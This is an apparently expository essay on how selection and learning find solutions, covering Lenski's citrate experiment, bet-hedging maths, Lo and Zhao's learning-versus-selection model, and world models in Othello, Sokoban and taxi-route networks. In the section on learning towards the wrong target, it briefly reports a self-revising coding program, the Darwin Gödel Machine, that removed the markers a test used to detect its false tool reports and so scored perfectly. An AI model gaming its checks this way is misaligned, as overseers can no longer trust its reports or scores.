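In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations from the same strain of *E. coli*, and his laboratory moved a sample of each into fresh medium every day. The medium contained only a little glucose, which kept the populations small, and about 12 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) explains that the citrate was part of a 1950 recipe designed for penicillin experiments, which laboratories had kept using for other purposes.

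The bacteria did not use this food for about 15 years. Shortly before generation 31,500, a cell in one of the populations acquired a weak ability to use it. Stronger citrate users took over soon after generation 33,000, and the population grew to several times its previous size. None of the other 11 populations has done the same since.

*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found that the crucial mutation had duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of the gene next to a switch that was active in oxygen. Further copies then strengthened the cell's ability to take in citrate.

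The long wait might have been due simply to a very rare mutation, or earlier mutations might have made citrate use easier to evolve. To find out, Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from samples that Lenski's laboratory had frozen at different points in the experiment (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008). They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria that had lived during the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to produce citrate users, though they still did so very rarely. Something in the population's history had apparently made the change easier.

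Leon and colleagues tested this by engineering the switched-on gene into bacteria from different times. They made in one step a change that had taken the population 31,500 generations, though they knew which change to make only because the bacteria had already evolved it. The change gave the original strain an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference the researchers could detect. In the bacteria in which it had evolved, the advantage was about 2%. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the intervening period, and in five of these it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

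Early in the experiment, therefore, a citrate user would probably have had a slight advantage but would have had to compete with mutants that had gained much more by using glucose better. Some of the mutations that spread during this period made the switched-on gene harmful. Later mutations removed this obstacle, and by then the population was improving more slowly, so a slightly better variant could survive long enough to improve further. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the change to an earlier adaptation to feeding on acetate, which other cells released. On either account, selection had for thousands of generations favoured what helped at the time, regardless of the large food supply that one more step would open up.

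Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that the population's history had little to do with it. They grew a different strain of *E. coli* with citrate as its only carbon source, and citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. The strain also evolved the ability within a week or two on Lenski's medium when they transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. The longer interval gave the bacteria more time with only citrate after the glucose ran out.

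Minnich and Hovde point out that Lenski's strain has a broken gene. To take in citrate, cells release another substance, such as succinate, and Lenski's bacteria needed a second mutation to recover it. Minnich and Hovde estimate that about one cell in 10¹⁴ would have both mutations, and the population had produced roughly that many cells by then.

This estimate treats the two mutations as a single chance event, but the weak citrate users appeared more than a thousand generations before the strong ones took over. It also doesn't explain why later bacteria did better than earlier ones when Blount and colleagues restarted evolution. Still, the experiments with the other strain show how much depends on whether the first step gives an advantage. Researchers who were looking for citrate use removed the easier food, and selection then produced it within days.

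Bacteria can evolve the ability to eat something without using it well. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* followed citrate-eating bacteria for another 2,500 generations, some of them on citrate alone. The bacteria adapted quickly, but many cells died, and their metabolism still seemed poorly suited to citrate.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People can improve things by reasoning, but also by copying what works and making small changes. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment designed to separate these two methods. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Participants tried to make it roll faster by sliding a weight on each spoke towards the centre or the rim.

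The participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast those wheels had gone. Fourteen chains worked this way. In another 14, each participant could also write a theory about the wheel for the next person.

Two things affect the wheel's speed. It rolls faster if the weights are close to the centre, because they are then easier to set spinning. It also gets a better start if more of the weight is placed where it begins by falling. To measure understanding, the researchers showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster.

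The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better at predicting which wheel would be faster. Passing on theories didn't speed up progress. Most theories dealt with only one of the two factors, and participants who inherited such a theory tended to explore that factor and neglect the other.

One objection is that a wheel with four sliding weights is easy to improve blindly. Small changes usually have small effects, so it resembles the series lamp much more than the staircase lamp. The participants' changes also weren't blind in the biologists' sense, because participants had some ideas, though incomplete, about what would help. In 2021 François Osiurak and colleagues published a partial replication in which understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They concluded that technical reasoning may be important for the gradual improvement of technology. Because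 the two results disagree, it isn't safe to say that understanding plays no part, but the first experiment does show that a group can improve a device without improving its explanation of how the device works.

### When learning helps selection

Learning during an organism's life can make a solution easier for selection to find, even if nothing the organism learns passes to its offspring. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

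Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a simulation in 1987. Each organism had 20 connections in its brain, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of settings was useful. As with the staircase lamp, a combination with 19 connections right was as useless as one with none right. In a population of 1,000 organisms that inherited all their settings, an organism with the right combination would be born about once in a thousand generations. Its offspring would probably not inherit that combination, because half their genes would come from a parent with the wrong settings.

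Hinton and Nowlan therefore let genes leave some connections undecided. At the start, a quarter of the genes specified the right setting, a quarter specified the wrong one and half left the choice open. During its life, each organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections, and stopped if it found the solution. An organism that never found it had a fitness of 1. One that found it had a fitness of:

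1 + 19 × (guesses remaining) / 1,000

An organism that succeeded on its 400th guess, for example, had a fitness of 12.4.

In the first generation, each organism has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of succeeding, so a population of 1,000 can expect a success roughly every two generations. Selection can then favour organisms with more of the right settings from birth, because they have fewer connections to guess and so usually find the solution sooner and leave more offspring. In the simulation, the genes for wrong settings soon almost disappeared and right settings became more common. Many connections stayed undecided, because organisms could learn the last few so quickly that inheriting them brought little benefit.

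Lifetime learning helped in two ways. It gave some advantage to organisms that were nearly right, which turned a single peak into a slope. It also allowed many more attempts, as 1,000 organisms could make up to a million guesses in a generation. That is enough for 20 connections, but with 40 the first success would take about a million generations.

The organisms in this simulation guessed at random, without any understanding, and needed only to recognise success when it came, as Thorndike's cats did when the door opened. Selection's task would be even easier if an organism could work out the settings from a few observations, but selection would first have to produce an organism with that ability.

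### A circuit that nobody designed

Selection can also find solutions that designers would miss. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The circuit occupied 100 cells of a chip whose connections a computer could change. Thompson's program tested each of 50 designs on the real chip, bred the best of them with some mutations, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations.

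An engineer would normally use a clock to keep the parts of such a circuit in step. Thompson didn't provide one, and the two tones oscillated much more slowly than the cells operate. The evolved circuit still distinguished them almost perfectly. Thompson found that well under half of the cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well if he disabled them. They probably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that the chip's manufacturer had not intended anyone to use.

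Engineers usually prevent such effects because these make a circuit's behaviour too hard to predict. They treat each part as fully on or fully off and use only the official connections between parts. These restrictions let them reason about a large circuit but exclude any design that depends on the details of the silicon. Thompson's program had no such restrictions, since it kept whatever scored well.

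This doesn't conflict with Valiant's proof that a learner can find anything that selection can. A learner can always imitate selection by trying random changes and keeping the best, as Thompson did. But engineers who accept only designs they can explain will never build a circuit like his. They may have good reason to be strict, because Thompson's circuit worked only within a limited range of temperatures and performed worse when he moved the design to a different part of the chip.

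## Which keeps up when the environment changes?

Living things, like Thompson's circuit, can do worse when conditions change, but they have several ways of coping. A lineage can keep a mixture of behaviours so that some of its members always suit the conditions. Its members can respond to signs of what is coming. After a lasting change, selection can spread a better variant, or individuals can learn something and pass it on. The valley of wet and dry years is simple enough that we can work out how fast a population would grow in each case.

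### Hedging against the weather

Suppose the valley's birds live for only one breeding season, and each leaves three descendants if it nests at the right site and none otherwise. Nothing in the spring shows whether the year will be wet, but 70% of years are. In any single year, a lineage that nests entirely on the hillside leaves the most descendants on average, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per bird, but it dies out in the first dry year.

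A lineage can avoid this if its members inherit a tendency to choose at random. Let f be the share that nest on the hillside. The lineage multiplies by 3f in a wet year and by 3(1 − f) in a dry one. Seven years in ten are wet, so its long-run growth per year is 3 × f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3.

| Share nesting on the hillside | Average growth in a single year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
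| 70% | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 2.10 | Extinction |

The lineage does best in the long run if the share of birds on the hillside matches the share of wet years. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, call this proportional betting. The best proportions don't depend on how many descendants birds leave at each site in its good years. If hillside birds left seven descendants in a wet year and riverside birds only three in a dry one, the best share on the hillside would still be 70%, because the larger number would raise the growth of every mixture by the same factor.

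Desert annual plants hedge in a similar way. After germinating, a plant gets one chance to reproduce, and in many years there isn't enough rain. Some of its seeds therefore wait in the ground for a year or more. When a drought kills the seedlings, the lineage survives through the seeds still in the ground.

Hedging is useful here because the whole valley has the same weather. If each hillside nest had an independent 30% risk of failure, a large lineage nesting only on the hillside would lose about 30% of its nests every year and never all of them at once. It would grow by a factor of 2.1 every year, and nesting anywhere else would slow its growth.

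### What a forecast is worth

Now suppose wet and dry years are equally common. Birds that could foresee the weather perfectly would multiply by 3 every year. Birds without a forecast do best by splitting evenly between the two sites, and multiply by 1.5. The weather has an entropy of 1 bit, in the terms used for the good regulator theorem, and each bit of entropy halves the lineage's yearly growth factor.

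Snow can remove some of this uncertainty. Suppose half of all springs are snowy, a snowy spring comes before a wet year 90% of the time, and a spring without snow comes before a dry year 90% of the time. The entropy that remains after a bird has looked at the mountains is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The snow therefore reduces uncertainty about the weather by 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the two. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that, in a case like this, responding to the cue multiplies long-run growth by 2 to the power of the mutual information. Here that is 2^0.53, or 1.44, so the birds multiply by 2.17 a year instead of 1.5. After ten years, a lineage that uses the snow will typically be about 40 times as large as one that started at the same size and ignored it.

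To get this benefit, the birds still have to hedge. In a snowy spring, 90% of them should nest uphill and 10% by the river. If every bird followed the snow cue, the lineage would grow faster in most years but die out the first time the cue was wrong. Its chance of surviving ten years would be only about 35%.

If every member of the population sees the same cue, the cue can add at most the mutual information to growth, and it may add less. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give an example in which the wrong choice isn't fatal. One kind of organism leaves five descendants in a wet year and one in a dry year, and the other leaves one in a wet year and three in a dry year. If 80% of years are wet, a lineage without a forecast does best by producing only the first kind. A perfect forecast would remove 0.72 bits of uncertainty but add only 0.32 bits of growth, because its only benefit would be to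 raise the number of descendants in dry years from one to three.

A weaker forecast might be worth nothing in this example. Suppose it put the chance of a wet year at 85% in some years and 75% in others. The forecast would contain information, but the lineage should produce only the first kind of organism in both cases, so using the forecast would change nothing.

A cue can also be worth more than its mutual information if each individual gets its own reading. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) attributes this to selection favouring the individuals that happened to get a better signal. In the valley, each bird might judge the coming weather from the plants around it and be right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Every bird could then follow its own judgement, because the birds that were wrong would keep the lineage spread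 between the sites. In any year, about 90% of the birds would be at the right site, so the lineage would multiply by 2.7, which is 1.8 times the rate without a forecast.

All these benefits depend on the cue still predicting which place is better. After people build the dam upstream, the riverside is better every year. Birds that hedge evenly still multiply by 1.5. Birds that respond to the snow multiply by 2.7 after a spring without snow but by only 0.3 after a snowy one. Over many years this averages out at 0.9, so their lineage shrinks by a tenth each year. Before the dam, this inherited response made them grow 1.44 times as fast as the birds that ignored the snow, but now it could wipe them out.

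### When sensing costs too much

Sensing uses resources even when it works. A bacterium that can detect an antibiotic has to build and run the sensing machinery all the time, including long periods when there is no antibiotic. Instead of sensing, it could switch at random between forms suited to different environments.

Suppose two environments alternate at unpredictable times, each lasting τ hours on average, and cells in the right form for the current environment grow faster than cells in the wrong one. The best rate for cells to switch forms at random is once every τ hours on average, the same rate at which the environment changes. Selection can bring a population to this rate without any cell detecting anything. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, the bacteria's mutation rate similarly came to suit the pace at which the required form changed.

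Random switching has two costs. Some cells keep switching to the form that is currently wrong, and after each change the few cells in the right form need time to multiply. If periods are long and a cell with a sensor can respond immediately, sensing is better only if its cost in growth rate, c, satisfies:

c < [1 + ln(dτ / 2)] / τ

Suppose cells in the right form double every hour and cells in the wrong form don't grow, which makes d about 0.69. When the environment changes every 100 hours on average, sensing is worthwhile if it slows growth by less than about 6.6%. When the environment changes every 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the limit is about 0.13%. The limit falls because a sensor slows growth for the whole time between changes, while the delay it avoids at each change is only slightly longer when changes are further apart.

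A sensor is more valuable when the next environment is harder to predict. If any of eight other environments could come next, a population that switches at random has to keep cells in all eight other forms. In this case, with changes every 100 hours, a sensor would be worthwhile as long as it slowed growth by no more than 9.6%.

*E. coli* may be an example of switching without sensing. A few of its cells spontaneously enter a slow-growing state in which they can survive long exposure to antibiotics. By 2005, researchers had found no sign that the cells detected the drug before they switched. We would expect this from the calculation if the bacteria rarely meet antibiotics in nature.

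Even when cells switch form at random, the population comes to match its environment, because cells in the right form multiply faster and soon make up most of the population. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) measures this match in bits. The population can thus have information about the present environment even if no cell has sensed anything. If the overall proportions of forms and environments are held fixed, the population grows faster when the match is closer.

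### After a lasting change

Hedging and forecasting help with weather that varies around a steady average. If the average itself changes, the old mixture of behaviours is no longer the best. The economists Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast selection and learning can correct the mixture. Their model has the same structure as the valley, with two actions and two kinds of year, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring.

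Lo and Zhao measure how badly a population is adapted by its growth regret. This is the growth rate it would have with the best mixture, minus the growth rate it has now, using natural logarithms. If a fraction p of years are wet and a fraction f of the birds nest uphill, the regret is:

R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − f)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Harper's proof, which here measures how far the mixture of behaviours is from the mixture of weather.

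Suppose the share of wet years in the valley rises from 50% to 90% and stays there. Nearly all the birds still inherit a tendency to split evenly between the sites. Their regret, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, is:

Δ = 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

These birds multiply by 1.5 a year, while a lineage that sends 90% of its members uphill multiplies by 2.17.

If such a lineage already exists, selection will spread it. Each wet year multiplies the ratio of the new lineage to the old one by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each dry year multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. One dry year therefore cancels the gains of nearly three wet years. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows by Δ each generation.

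A variant that starts as one bird in a million takes about ln(1,000,000) / 0.37, or 38 generations, to reach half the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. Until near the end of the delay, the population is almost as badly adapted as it was just after the change. If no bird carries the new tendency, the delay never ends, because the model leaves out mutation. The calculation also assumes that the rare lineage has many members. A lineage of one bird could die out in its first year by choosing the wrong site.

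Once the new lineage is common, the population's regret falls at a long-run rate of 2Δ, or 0.74 per generation, so it roughly halves each generation. The rate is twice Δ because, when the share of badly adapted birds is small, regret is roughly proportional to the square of that share, so halving the share cuts regret to about a quarter.

Learning gives the old lineage another way to improve. Lo and Zhao assume that in each generation its members close a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the best behaviour, and pass the improvement on. With a λ of 0.1, the share nesting uphill would rise from 50% to 54%, then to 57.6%, and continue towards 90%. They call this Lamarckian evolution, because offspring inherit what their parents acquired. Young birds could pick up the improvement by copying their parents, and people pass improvements on by teaching.

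With inherited learning, regret declines in the long run at a rate of −2 ln(1 − λ). Learning therefore beats selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.31 in the valley. The old lineage there grows about 31% less per generation than it could, so learning must close more than 31% of the behavioural gap.

But the long-run comparison is misleading if the best variant is rare. A population with a λ of only 0.1 is well below the threshold, yet it closes 98% of the gap in 38 generations. Selection alone, starting from one bird in a million, typically closes about half in that time. It overtakes the slow learners only after about 50 generations, when both populations are so close to the best mixture that the difference hardly matters.

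Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations of a smaller change, in which the chance of one kind of year rose from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 had the best behaviour at the start, and λ was 0.1. They also simulated agents that could try out variants of their behaviour before learning. Each variant closed a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picked the best. The table shows the average number of generations it took to reduce regret to a given fraction of its initial value.

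| Regret remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Learning after trying one variant | Learning after trying ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The seed penalty accounted for most of the time selection needed. Selection took 35 generations to go from 10% of the initial regret to 0.1%, and inherited learning took 22, a much smaller difference than at the start. Trying more variants always helped, but with diminishing returns, because no variant could close more than half the gap.

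### Where the learner's advantage comes from

These results assume that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction. Lo and Zhao say that they specify how fast individuals learn, but not how. A real bird would have to discover that wet years had become more common, and it would get little evidence from a single year.

Suppose a long-lived bird thinks that either half of all years are wet or 90% are, and initially gives the second possibility a probability of one in a million. If it reasons perfectly, each wet year will multiply the odds of the second possibility by 1.8 and each dry year will multiply them by 0.2. These numbers are the same as for selection, as expected, because selection matches Bayes' theorem. The bird would therefore need about 38 years to think both possibilities equally likely. Reasoning is no faster than selection if the bird starts with the same odds as the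 population and receives the same evidence.

The bird can do better if it has other evidence, such as the river rising day after day or the glacier above the valley starting to melt. It can also do better by starting with more reasonable odds. If it started by considering the two possibilities equally likely, it would typically take about 12 years to become 99% sure that the climate had changed. Unlike selection, an agent that understands why years are wet can use observations that have never affected how many young it raised.

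People can learn much faster than this. Someone who reads that engineers have built a dam may change their mind within a minute. But setting λ high means assuming that the learner has access to this kind of evidence and interprets it correctly.

### Learning towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider agents that learn quickly but aim at the wrong behaviour, because their evaluator, which might be a test or an animal's own sense of what has gone well, favours a mixture other than the best one. The agents improve just as fast as before by the evaluator's standard, but their true regret never disappears, and trying more variants only takes them to the wrong mixture sooner.

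In the valley, the birds might learn by returning to sites that seemed comfortable, and this might lead 80% of them to nest uphill when the best share is 90%. Their regret would be only about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for birds that still split evenly. But learning alone would never remove the remaining 0.04.

Natural selection can still correct the error if some birds inherit the right tendency, because it depends on how many young the birds raise and not on how comfortable they are. It removes large errors quickly, but a small one like this may last a very long time. With an advantage of only 0.04, a lineage that started as one bird in a million would need about 380 generations to reach half the population, ten times as long as it would have needed against birds that never learned. If the learners had instead settled on sending only 30% of their number uphill, they would have done so badly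 that the right lineage could reach half the population in about 17 generations.

This resembles Branwen's picture of a slow outer process that keeps a fast inner one in check. Lo and Zhao are mainly concerned with artificial intelligence, where the inner process may run with no such check. They describe how one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding program that revises itself, got a perfect score on a test for false reports about the tools it had used. It had removed the markers the test used to detect these reports, which counted as an improvement under the program's rules.

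### How much information selection can gather

In the valley, selection has to change only one tendency. Real organisms have thousands of genes, and selection can work on many of them at once. How much information can selection build up in a genome per generation?

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines this information by comparing what evolves under selection with what would have evolved without it. DNA has four letters, so selection adds 2 bits if it fixes one letter at a position that would otherwise have been random. It adds less if it only makes one letter more likely than the others.

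They prove that a population of N individuals can gain at most kNC bits per generation. The number k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce:

C = Σ x_g × w_g × log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is the fitness of that genotype divided by the average fitness. If all individuals reproduce equally, C is zero and selection produces no gain. C is also limited, because an animal can raise only so many young. In a population of constant size, if no individual can leave more than eight times the average number of offspring, C is at most 3 bits.

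Earlier researchers had derived a much stricter limit, under which a population could gain only C bits per generation, however large it was. Hledík and colleagues explain that this holds only when selection is very strong. Suppose a population of 1,024 asexual individuals contains one with a useful mutation, and only that individual is allowed to breed. The mutation takes over in one generation. Without selection, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually taking over, so selection adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. But C is also 10, so the population gains only one bit per unit of C.

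When selection is weak, the gain can approach N bits per unit of cost. A slight advantage makes a mutation a little more likely to take over, and little of the cost goes toward making it spread faster. Each such mutation adds almost no information, but a genome can collect tiny amounts from thousands of places. In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 genes that each had a slight effect on fitness. Selection maintained about 0.09 bits per gene, or 88 bits in total, although the individuals differed very little in how much they reproduced.

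Sexual reproduction helps populations keep up with a changing environment. As *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes, the physicist David MacKay showed that selection gathers information faster when organisms recombine their genes than when they reproduce without sex. Without recombination, useful mutations in different lineages compete with each other, and most are lost.

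Hledík and colleagues apply their limit to humans, assuming an effective population of 10,000 and a modest cost of selection of 0.03. Selection could then gain at most 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection must have been strong and changes in the environment can reverse earlier progress.

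The 600 bits per generation are spread over the whole genome and concern everything that affects survival, from digestion to disease, so a population could gain information at the maximum rate and still take 38 generations to respond to wetter weather. A bird that finds out once a year whether the weather was wet gains at most 1 bit a year from this, but a learner can direct its attention to whatever has just changed.

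### When does learning evolve?

Despite these advantages, selection doesn't produce learning everywhere, because learning helps only if experience identifies the best action more often than the usual action is best. In the simplest version of the valley, suppose one site is best in 80% of years. A bird that always goes there is right 80% of the time, so a bird that goes by its own experience does better only if experience points to the right site more than 80% of the time. Learning is useless if the best action never changes or if past experience is no guide to the present.

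Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) write in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that biologists broadly agree that the predictability and pace of change are crucial. But this is hard to check by comparing species, because nobody knows exactly how their surroundings changed in the past.

Fruit flies breed so quickly that experimenters can control how their environment changes over many generations. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) did this for 30 generations, varying how reliable the flies' experience was and how fixed the best action was. As the theory predicted, whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two.

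The comparison with a fixed rule may be too simple, though. In another experiment, flies could lay eggs on a medium that tasted of either orange or pineapple, and the same choice was always best for each population. The populations that had a chance to learn which medium to avoid evolved to learn better, even though learning should have been unnecessary. One possible reason is that their inborn preference was still weak, so learning could help a fly avoid the wrong medium.

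Learning may also have drawbacks that the valley leaves out. Flies bred to cope with poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, were worse at learning. Selection for one trait can evidently weaken another, which may be why flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could.

Selection can also affect what animals learn about. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) varied how reliable colours and smells were as guides for flies that could learn from both. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which smell had been the reliable guide learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from populations in which colour had been reliable did the reverse. The rat's readiness to connect a smell with sickness could have evolved in the same way, over many generations in which smell was a better guide to poison than any other feature of the food.

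## Do trained neural networks act on understanding?

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them so that the output scores better. Training requires no understanding of the task, just as the selection that made flies better at learning about smells required no understanding of smells. The trained network may still contain a model of its task and use it.

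### Training as a kind of selection

Training most resembles selection when a network learns from rewards. The network produces several answers to a question, a scorer marks them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, also finds selection in training without rewards. In that case, the random starting weights provide the variation, and training strengthens those that reduce errors and weakens the others. Erden notes that this variation arises only once, whereas a living population keeps mutating. However, a network that learns from rewards usually chooses its answers partly at random, so it keeps producing new behaviour for training to keep or discard.

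The main difference is that mutations are blind, while gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight, so its changes are directed in the biologists' sense. In a network with a million weights, a small random step typically improves or worsens performance only about a thousandth as much as a step of the same size in the calculated direction.

Training also doesn't need a population. A computer can adjust a single network millions of times, and a bad setting disappears when a later adjustment overwrites it. But gradient descent has no more foresight than selection. It finds small changes that help with the present examples, whatever tasks may come later. When a network learns from rewards alone, training can strengthen only the kinds of action the network has taken.

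All this concerns how a network acquires its behaviour. To find out how the network produces that behaviour, researchers have to look inside it or test it in new situations.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so one move can change much of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to continue lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3". The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

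*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that, at its best, the network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on games that included them. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. A memorised list like the one in Block's machine would have had no entries for the games left out of training.

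Legal moves can be weak evidence in other games, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

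The Othello researchers therefore used probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Their probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time with the trained network and 26.2% with a network that had random weights. The comparison matters because a probe can learn to work out part of the answer itself.

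The simplest kind of probe, which only adds up internal signals, failed at first. In 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that it worked if researchers used it to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour. The network had apparently learned a code that suited its task, since the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that, with this code, simple probes were right 90.8% of the time in the first of the network's eight layers and 99.5% of the time in the last. So when researchers fail to find a model in a network, they may only have looked for the wrong code.

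A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the Othello findings with a story about an animal that calls out legal moves after hearing people play. Someone finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current board. If moving a seed changed the animal's next call to suit the new layout, the animal would clearly be using the grid. Similarly, the Othello researchers altered the network's internal record of a square, and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

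Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn this idea into a definition. For example, a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner uses a world model if it computes the robot's position on a floor plan from the camera image, then uses that position to control the motors. They add checks that the supposed model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

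Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on Othello and found that their internal representations of the game were very similar. With the most training data, less than 0.1% of each model's moves were illegal when it predicted one move, but 2.8% to 6.2% were illegal when it had to produce two in a row.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello could apply what they had learned to new questions. They gave each possible board an arbitrary answer, yes or no, and trained the networks on 100 examples. The networks often gave different answers for the same board when the moves had come in a different order. Yet the earlier training on Othello helped with the more natural question of which colour had more discs. One type of network answered this correctly 95.6% of the time with that training and 75.4% without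 it. When the researchers trained a network to predict the whole board, many of the wrong boards it predicted allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. It had evidently kept the information it needed for its original task and lost some of the rest.

The original network tracks a board, but it does not choose moves in order to win. It was trained mainly on games of random legal moves, so predicting which move would lead to a better position did not help it in training. It therefore has an internal model but does not show action based on understanding.

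### Plans in a puzzle player

An agent trained to solve the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to acting on understanding. The player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned from rewards over 250 million steps. Its designers had not given it a separate model of the game or a planning program.

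Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the agent's internal activity did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and sometimes the agent replaced a blocked short route with a longer one.

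The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. During the pause, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was improving its plan. Early in training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time these internal routes appeared.

To test whether the agent used the routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They changed its internal activity to mark the short path as one it would never take, and marked the first step of the long path. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time.

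This is good evidence of action based on understanding, because the agent's choices depend on internal predictions of what it and the boxes will do. The theorems about world models could not have shown this dependence. The evidence that the agent compares plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples. The agent's internal layout matches the grid, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether such planning would arise in any environment.

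Psychologists would call the Sokoban agent's training model-free, yet it produced an agent that plans. Akam and colleagues showed that a learner with fixed responses can look like a planner without being one.

### The taxi driver's map

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues reported apparently strong evidence against internal models. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

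This network did badly when the researchers forced detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. Another network, trained on random journeys, did much better, but only about half its routes were valid when the chance was 75%. The map that the researchers reconstructed from this second network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets, and they concluded that the network was far from having recovered the real map.

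Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network that had learned from random journeys and found an accurate map. When the taxi was at an intersection, they could tell so from this activity at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the taxi's position in the network's internal record without changing its actual route. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the false position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they substituted a random intersection.

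The network also had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

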